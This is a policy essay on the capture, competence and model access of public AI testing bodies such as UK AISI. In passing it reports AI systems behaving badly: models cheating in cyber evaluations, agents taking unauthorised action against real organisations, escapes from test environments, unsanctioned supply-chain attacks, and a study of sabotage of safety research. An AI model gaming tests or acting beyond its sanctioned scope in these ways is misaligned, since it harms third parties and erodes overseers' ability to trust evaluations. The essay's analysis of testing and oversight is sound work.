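Some features of the work at UK AISI and its American counterpart make capture less likely. Teams run the tests, so an engineer who wanted to protect a developer would have to get skewed results past colleagues, some of whom may hope to work for its rivals. Outside researchers can test a model once it is released, and the testers would be embarrassed if they reported no serious problems and someone broke the model within a week. The bodies also test several developers' models in similar ways, which makes lenient treatment of one developer easier to spot.

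Developers also have reasons to hire tough testers. If a public team finds a way around a model's safeguards before release, the developer can fix it, and the person who found it has shown a skill that safety teams want. Developers probably have less reason to welcome an overall judgement that a model is dangerous, which could delay a product or bring government restrictions. A tester who hopes for a job might therefore search hard for individual flaws but hesitate to conclude that the model is dangerous. The temptation to soften the conclusion should be stronger at the European AI Office, whose findings can lead to fines, than at UK AISI, which has no regulatory power.

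Other features make capture more likely. A handful of developers employ most of the specialists, so almost every company that might hire a tester is one whose models they test. Testers who don't know which developer will hire them may go a little easier on all of them, as patent examiners did with firms in the area where they wanted to work. Comparing results across developers wouldn't reveal this leniency.

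AI researchers also stand to gain more than patent examiners from moving to industry. Tabakovic and Wollmann estimate that patent examiners with a couple of years' experience earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while new patent attorneys earn up to $160,000. An AI researcher who moves to a developer can multiply their pay several times. If favours increase with hiring, as they did among patent examiners, relying on researchers' good character is risky now, while developers are competing to hire them.

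Checks are weakest for unreleased models, which outsiders can't test for themselves. A tester can affect the outcome without falsifying anything, for example by stopping runs early or accepting a developer's assurance that better scaffolding wouldn't help.

Even a strong bias would be hard to prove from the results. Researchers would need roughly 340 decisions about testers' future employers and another 340 about other companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of ten percentage points, about the size of the one in patents. A body that judged 30 models a year would take more than 20 years to make that many decisions.

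Testing bodies would do better to copy Moody's and have a second team repeat a sample of tests, including the choice of time limits and scaffolding. The second team should start without seeing the first team's conclusions. This would take up staff time, which UK AISI is short of, but it would catch honest mistakes as well as favours.

The final-year problem at Moody's is a particular worry for bodies that hire on short terms. If researchers stay for two years, half the work comes from people in their last year, compared with a quarter if they stay for four. Persuading researchers to stay longer, for example with better pay, would therefore reduce the share of tests run by someone about to look for a job.

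### Cooling-off periods and who they deter

Kempf's results favour a narrow ban that covers only jobs at firms the analyst recently rated. A ban on all banking jobs would prevent the same favours but also remove much of the incentive to become good at rating. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) reach a similar view in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, using a theoretical model in which a conditional restriction lets skilled regulators keep some of their career prospects.

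A narrow ban would be hard to design for AI testers. For someone who had spent the year testing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it would cover most of the best-paid jobs in the field. It would cover fewer jobs if it applied only to the people who signed off a developer's results, or if each tester worked on one or two developers' models at a time. The second arrangement would make testers more dependent on particular companies, and regulators rotate inspectors to avoid that kind of dependence.

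Besides requiring recusal during job talks, a testing body could have colleagues recheck any work a departing researcher had done on the new employer's models over the previous 12 months. The recheck would cover that period because ratings at Moody's got worse in analysts' final year. It would not delay anyone's career, and researchers would know about it in advance.

Most of the American evidence on post-employment rules concerns bans on contacting former colleagues, not on taking a job. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that extending the federal ban on contact from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. Abolishing it would raise recruitment by 0.2% and leniency by 1.7%. These small effects would probably be even smaller for AI researchers. An engineer who joins a developer to train models rarely needs to contact the government, so a ban on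 contact would barely affect them or reduce the temptation to be lenient. A rule that kept them out of work for a year would affect them far more, but these estimates don't cover such rules.

The study also shows that officials can avoid a rule that depends on salary. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found that congressional staff did so by keeping their pay just under the threshold after a 2007 law barred better-paid staff from lobbying their former employers for a year. If UK AISI applied a cooling-off period only to its top two pay levels, some researchers might turn down promotion. A rule based on which unreleased models someone had tested would be harder to avoid.

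There is some evidence that restrictions on later employment put off capable people. Law and Long (2011) compared public utility commissioners in American states with and without such restrictions. Commissioners in states with restrictions had less expertise, served shorter terms and were less likely to move to the private sector afterwards. The rules may therefore have worked as intended while reducing commissioners' expertise. However, states that pass such laws may differ in other ways, such as having had more scandals.

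*Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) has a stronger design, because American states restricted lobbying by former legislators at different times. After a state passed such a law, fewer new candidates ran for its legislature. In the 2025 version of the paper, incumbents were also less likely to leave, and more elections went uncontested. According to a Cato Institute brief on the work, the politicians who became lobbyists were better educated than the rest, which suggests that the laws may discourage some of the most qualified people. The study didn't measure whether the laws reduced capture, according to the same brief.

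*Jumping Without Parachutes* (Gamalerio and Trombetta, 2025) finds instead that cooling-off laws for politicians mostly deter people with less education and skill, who presumably depend more on political connections for their next job. Most AI researchers, however, could get an industry job without ever working for the government, so a cooling-off period would take away an option they already have, and the best researchers would lose the most.

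The SEC once exempted supervisory lawyers, accountants and other middle managers from the one-year ban on contact, arguing that the ban made it hard to recruit from industry. Its inspector general criticised the exemption in 2011 for creating opportunities for abuse. The SEC ended the exemption in 2013, stating that it was "no longer experiencing undue hardship" in hiring, according to POGO's *SEC Finally Finalizes Revolving Door Rule*.

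By then Congress had raised the SEC's pay and its turnover had fallen. The order probably matters because, as De Chiara and Schwarz note, regulators may accept lower pay if they expect to earn more in industry later. A body that restricts those later jobs has to make up some of the difference. Retention is already a problem for many regulators. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of people who started at a bank regulator in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and that the better educated left sooner. Amit Seru, one of Lucca's co-authors, told PBS that shutting the revolving door would be devastating for agencies that depend on a steady supply of talent.

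If UK AISI wanted to impose a real waiting period, it would therefore be safer to first find the money to raise salaries or to pay people while they wait.

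## Can a public verifier stay competent when developers hold the expertise?

Better pay and sensible waiting periods would help a public body keep people who can run hard tests and interpret the results. They would do less to secure the other things a verifier needs, which are access to the models and knowledge recent enough to fit what developers are building now. An experienced team without access to an unreleased model has to wait for its release. A team that has the model but learned its methods two years ago may stop a run too early and record that the model failed.

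UK AISI has technical staff but no right to access developers' models. The European AI Office has legal powers, but many of its staff are not technical. UK AISI has the longest public record of testing, so it provides the best evidence of what about 100 people can achieve.

### What about 100 people have done

By May 2026, UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to a New York Times report published in The Indian Express. Its red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team gives its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

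This record shows that the testers can break safeguards that developers thought good enough to release, but not how many gaps the testers missed. Because every model failed, the record also does little to help a minister decide which developer to trust.

UK AISI's best-known work is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which it published six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. One of the two kinds of test the evaluation describes is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

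The other test used simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

The institute could publish so quickly partly because it already had the tests and years of results for comparison. Its charts go back to models from late 2022. It may also have received the model before the announcement.

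Experience probably mattered most in interpreting the results. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of the systems that control industrial equipment. An inexperienced tester might have reported this as reassuring for power stations. UK AISI explained that the model got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The institute also noted that scores were still rising when runs hit the limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and that the networks had no defenders.

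UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September. Later that month it published results from a different kind of test, of whether the model would do harmful things that nobody had asked for. AISI found that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software or suppliers the target relies on.

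After April, the institute built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The Zero Energy results came in December and showed that Astra and its successor had taken over a hardened network. Help Net Security reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on any earlier range.

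Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre used the results to advise organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Few public bodies could have given him the dated evidence behind that advice. It ran from a weak network in April to a hardened one in December.

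### The letter to the Prime Minister

The institute has also used its knowledge to warn ministers, most publicly in its directors' letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 30 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes parts of the letter. The directors thought AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had become a much closer prospect in recent months. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

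A body of about 100 people had evidently persuaded the prime minister. Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee the same day. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

The letter's influence doesn't show that the directors had verified its contents, though. Many of its figures came from developers, so the directors were partly passing on what companies had told them, along with their own judgement of how seriously to take it. Burnham also decided when the public would see the letter, by asking the institute to publish it, and another prime minister could keep such a letter private.

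### Mistakes in the institute's own tests

Testing dangerous models is itself dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation at UK AISI in the summer of 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's account of the incident, the institute had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. It also announced security changes and acknowledged that more work remained.

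The institute also found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, gaining credit in ways the testers hadn't intended. Testers who don't read the records of what a model did may count those runs as successes and overstate its skill.

Anthropic had its own escapes from test environments around the same time, so the incident doesn't suggest that UK AISI was unusually careless. But preventing such incidents requires security engineers, and a government budgeting for AI researchers might overlook them. The institute presumably lost some goodwill by publishing the details, but it gave outsiders a better reason to believe its other findings.

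### Access that others can withdraw

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to vetted American organisations only. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The company promoted the model as its most advanced for biology and cybersecurity, the subjects on which the British government most wants early warning.

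A government source told the Financial Times that national security officials were worried that Anthropic's refusal to give Britain access to a new model might be the start of a trend. Some in Whitehall suspected that the American administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, though nobody had confirmed it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the article. The newspaper had reported a month earlier that the Cabinet Office wanted an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to new models.

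On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about the report in the House of Commons. Burnham agreed that AI poses risks to national security and said it could also help keep the country safer. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release "only last week", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*.

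Neither of them explained why the institute didn't have Mythos 5.1. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, gave a more direct answer in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that the institute was talking to the company daily. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that he also credited the institute's "trusted relationships" for its ability to test models that represent big jumps in capability.

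The government was right that it hadn't lost access in general. But the Astra tests couldn't show what Mythos 5.1 would do, and someone who read only the Cabinet Office statement might not have realised that anything was missing.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic declined to comment. Its launch announcement had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

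The White House's request makes it harder to blame Anthropic alone, since the company may have been following its government's wishes. Two weeks before the request became public, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, had described the company as declining to submit its model. Whether the decision was the company's or the government's affects whom UK AISI should negotiate with, but its testers lack the model either way.

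On 12 October, nearly six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access following close work with the Americans. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

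Even if American checks only delay British ones, the delay could leave UK AISI with too little time. A developer that plans to release a model four weeks after finishing it might give the US government the first three weeks. UK AISI would then have one week for its own tests, and its staff already blame tight schedules for stress.

### Would a legal right to test help?

In a letter that the UK Parliament published, Chi Onwurah objected to Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic and asked the government whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. She wrote it after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Royal Statistical Society wanted regulators to be able to demand evidence that high-risk AI systems are accurate and reliable in practice.

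A British law could require developers to submit a model for testing before they sell it in Britain. That would stop a company from refusing simply because a test was inconvenient. The law would be much less use for a model that a developer keeps for its own staff in California, or when an American export ban prevents a company from complying. A developer could also release the model in Britain later than elsewhere, which would anger British customers more than it hurt the developer.

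Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its adjustable values, and test it without permission or supervision. In July, UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps, but Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

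A verifier that lost all cooperation from developers could therefore still learn roughly what the strongest models could do half a year earlier. It could then tell hospitals what criminals can download, but it could not give warning before a release. The verifier could also pay to use closed models like any customer, but they would have their safeguards on. Testers would normally need the developer's help to switch the safeguards off, as UK AISI did for Zero Energy.

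For now, a public verifier can best protect its voluntary access to models by being useful to developers. UK AISI's testers find flaws that developers want to fix, at no charge to the developers. Good testers give developers a reason to cooperate, and access to unreleased models attracts good testers. If enough senior researchers left, a developer might decide that the institute's tests weren't worth the trouble, and the next round of recruits would have less reason to apply.

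A body in this position also has a reason to be tactful in public. It can publish a finding that embarrasses a developer, as UK AISI has done, but it has to consider whether the developer will then provide its next model on time. A legal right to test would therefore be valuable even if developers never refused access.

### How quickly knowledge goes out of date

UK AISI has repeatedly had to revise its estimate of how fast models are improving. It tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time human experts would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newest models were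 also becoming too good for the tests.

Zero Energy also surprised the institute, which had expected it to stay difficult for some time, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). If new models surprise people who test models every week, someone who left a developer two years ago and lost touch presumably knows much less about them.

A simple model shows how a body might keep up by recruiting. It is an illustration, and its inputs are invented. Let K be the share of a team's knowledge that is current. During a year, a share d of that knowledge goes out of date, which leaves (1 − d)K. A share q of the staff then leave, and their replacements arrive with a share c of current knowledge. The team's new level is:

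(1 − q)(1 − d)K + cq

The level stops changing when it equals K. Solving for K gives the share at which the team eventually settles:

K = cq / (q + d − qd)

If recruits come straight from developers and know everything current, c is 1. With a quarter of the staff leaving each year and 40% of knowledge going out of date, K is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.4 − 0.1), or 45%. A team that started fully up to date would fall to 70% after one year, 57% after two and 50% after three. Other inputs give very different results:

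| Staff replaced each year (q) | Knowledge going out of date each year (d) | Recruits' share of current knowledge (c) | Share the team settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 100% | 45% |
| 25% | 10% | 100% | 77% |
| 15% | 40% | 100% | 31% |
| 15% | 10% | 100% | 64% |
| 50% | 40% | 100% | 71% |
| 25% | 40% | 50% | 23% |

Access mainly affects d, because staff who regularly work with unreleased AI models and can ask developers' engineers about them lose touch more slowly. In the model, cutting d from 40% to 10% helps slightly more than doubling turnover from 25% to 50%, and it doesn't require the body to replace half its staff every year. Negotiating better access therefore also helps a government keep its existing staff up to date.

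Recruits' own knowledge matters just as much. The level of knowledge the team settles at is proportional to c, so if recruits arrive with half the current knowledge, that level is halved too. This is the strongest argument for hiring or borrowing people directly from developers, and a problem for recruiting only from universities.

Turnover brings in people with new knowledge, a benefit that the market-pay view tends to overlook. When turnover falls from 25% to 15% and nothing else changes, the team settles at 31% up to date instead of 45%. On these assumptions, a pay rise that persuaded everybody to stay could leave the team less up to date. Better access would more than make up for this, since the team settles at 64% with 15% turnover if its knowledge ages slowly.

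### What the model omits

The model's most important omission is learning on the job. It assumes staff only lose knowledge after they arrive, so a team that never hired anyone would eventually know nothing current. In practice, researchers read, run experiments and learn from new colleagues. Suppose that each year, before recruits arrive, the staff learn half of the current knowledge they lack. If 40% of knowledge goes out of date each year, the team's share of current knowledge settles at 81% with 25% turnover and 77% with 15%, so most of the advantage of high turnover disappears. Time for research may therefore be as valuable as new recruits, and a team that spends every week on urgent tests has little time for research.

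The model also leaves out institutional memory. Someone who has tested ten AI models remembers which results turned out to be errors and which engineers at a developer answer questions honestly. A recruit with current knowledge has none of that and may need months to become useful. In the formula, replacing an out-of-date colleague with a current one always counts as a gain, which is wrong if the person who left was the only one who understood the test software.

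The formula also leaves out independence. The recruits with the most current knowledge usually come from developers, and they often hold shares they can't sell and have friends there they may want to work with again. The formula ranks these recruits above everyone else, so a body that used no other rule would have the best-informed staff but also the most conflicts of interest.

Some kinds of expertise go out of date faster than others. A trick for getting past one model's safeguards may stop working within weeks, whereas statistics and network security change slowly. A body could reasonably let its statisticians stay for 20 years while bringing in model specialists for two or three.

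### AI tools from the companies under test

AI tools can replace some staff time, but they may come from the developer under scrutiny. UK AISI's engineers used frontier models in July to look for misconfigurations in the institute's research platform, and its free Transect software helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did over a long task. Testers also use models as automatic graders. According to AI Tech Connect, a small website, the institute used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to run a study of whether four models, three of them Anthropic's, would sabotage safety research. AI Tech Connect doesn't suggest that this skewed the result, but an examiner model from the same company might share the blind spots of the models it examines, and the company could change or withdraw it. Donations can create a similar dependence. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports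 that OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in model credits alongside a new government laboratory for detecting biological threats (the article prints euros, but its dollar conversion fits pounds). Testers can reduce the risk by using a rival's model or an open-weight one as a second grader and having people check a sample of the grades, which still takes skilled staff, but fewer of them.

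### An office that scores Congress

Other public bodies have had to check people who knew more than they did. The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 so that it wouldn't have to rely on the president's budget officials for estimates. The CBO's staff of about 275, mostly economists and policy analysts, estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full congressional committee approves. The office makes no policy recommendations.

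The CBO has a big advantage over an AI testing body because the people whose proposals it scores don't employ most of the experts. Economists work in universities, central banks, think tanks and companies, so an analyst who tells a committee chair that a bill will cost twice as much as promised can still find another job. The office can therefore hire specialists who have no ties to the committee, and it competes on pay more with universities and other agencies than with a few very rich companies.

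The office also has stronger access, because the 1974 law authorises its director to get data directly from government departments, whereas UK AISI depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Much of the knowledge the office needs is in published research, which usually stays useful for years, and academic advisers review its work.

The Congressional Budget Office still makes large mistakes. In 2010 it projected that about 21 million people would get health insurance through the Affordable Care Act's new marketplaces in 2016, but only about half as many did. Because it had published the estimate and enrolment figures are public, anyone could see the error and argue about its causes. It also publishes reviews of its own forecasting record. Outsiders can rarely check an assessment of an unreleased AI model in this way.

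The comparison suggests that a public verifier can be both expert and independent when experts have many possible employers. Frontier AI is far from meeting that condition, with industry producing over 90% of notable models. Governments could improve this somewhat by funding large-scale research at universities and nonprofits, which would give testers other places to work before and after joining a public verifier.

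### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is a closer match, because a handful of manufacturers employ many of the people who understand a new airliner. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an aircraft is safe, has for decades let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. Under its current system, a company can run a unit whose members it pays to check designs for the FAA. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45 staff.

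Delegation has advantages. Without it, the FAA would have to hire many more engineers, and most of them would know less about Boeing's aircraft than Boeing's own staff. Flying also became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on delegation.

The 737 MAX showed how public verification can fail. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Late in development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The software relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

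In 2019, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. It concluded that delegating certification work to manufacturers doesn't make aircraft less safe if the FAA stays closely involved. But FAA staff had known too little about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Only one of them stood trial, and a jury acquitted him.

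In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the company's checkers who responded said they had felt undue pressure. They were judging their employer's work on their employer's schedule, a more direct conflict than most that public AI testers or embedded evaluators face.

The FAA had the legal power that UK AISI lacks. It could have demanded any document about MCAS and refused to certify the aircraft, but it didn't because its staff didn't know the software had become dangerous. A law giving British testers access to every model would have the same weakness if nobody on the staff knew which training records to ask for, or noticed that a developer had changed a model after the test.

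Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual members of these units and authorises money for the agency to recruit engineers and software experts. Lawmakers evidently thought that relying on a company's experts requires more public experts. UK AISI is better placed than the FAA was in one respect, because it runs its own tests of finished models. But its position is much closer to the FAA's when it has to judge a developer's account of training or internal use.

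### Testing a model and judging its advice

So far the evidence is mostly about dangerous abilities, which testers can often measure directly. They can set a goal, such as taking over the simulated network in the Mythos Preview tests, then repeat the run and count the successes. Testers most need model specialists and experts in the danger itself, such as hackers and microbiologists.

Judging policy advice is different because there is no hidden flag to confirm a correct answer. Suppose a department asks an AI system whether to cut a housing benefit, and the system answers that the cut would save £300 million a year. That figure depends on how many tenants would move, how many would become homeless and what councils would then have to spend on them. An economist can check those assumptions, and a lawyer has to check whether ministers have the power to make the cut and whether it would break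 equality law. The true saving may not be known for years, and even then nobody can observe what would have happened without the cut.

Model specialists can still help by asking the same question in 50 different ways to see whether the answer changes, or by checking whether the system is telling officials what they want to hear. UK AISI found in April 2026 that a user's phrasing affects how much a model flatters them. An official who writes "explain why this cut would save money" may therefore get more support for the cut than one who asks what the cut would do.

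Tests of the model alone wouldn't settle whether the department should rely on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argues that we learn very little about the safety of a product from evaluations of the underlying model, such as GPT-4, because safety also depends on how people use the product. A model that is useful to an official who asks it for objections to a policy they already understand would be risky for one who pastes its first answer into a briefing for the minister. UK AISI has also found that chatbots can change people's political opinions, so an official without expertise in the subject may find bad advice convincing.

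This work would be easier to staff. The British government already employs thousands of economists and lawyers, who don't have million-pound offers from OpenAI. The Royal Statistical Society wants statisticians and data scientists to help identify gaps in AI regulation. Statisticians could compare thousands of answers to find a slant that no single answer reveals. For example, an economist reading one briefing would probably not notice if a model gave slightly more lenient advice about regulating its own developer.

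Access would also be easier. The government can keep records of what its officials asked, what the system answered and what the officials did next, and examine them without a developer's permission. A body that checked advice would still need a few people who understand frontier models, but most of its staff could come from outside the AI industry, just as most CBO staff come from outside Congress.
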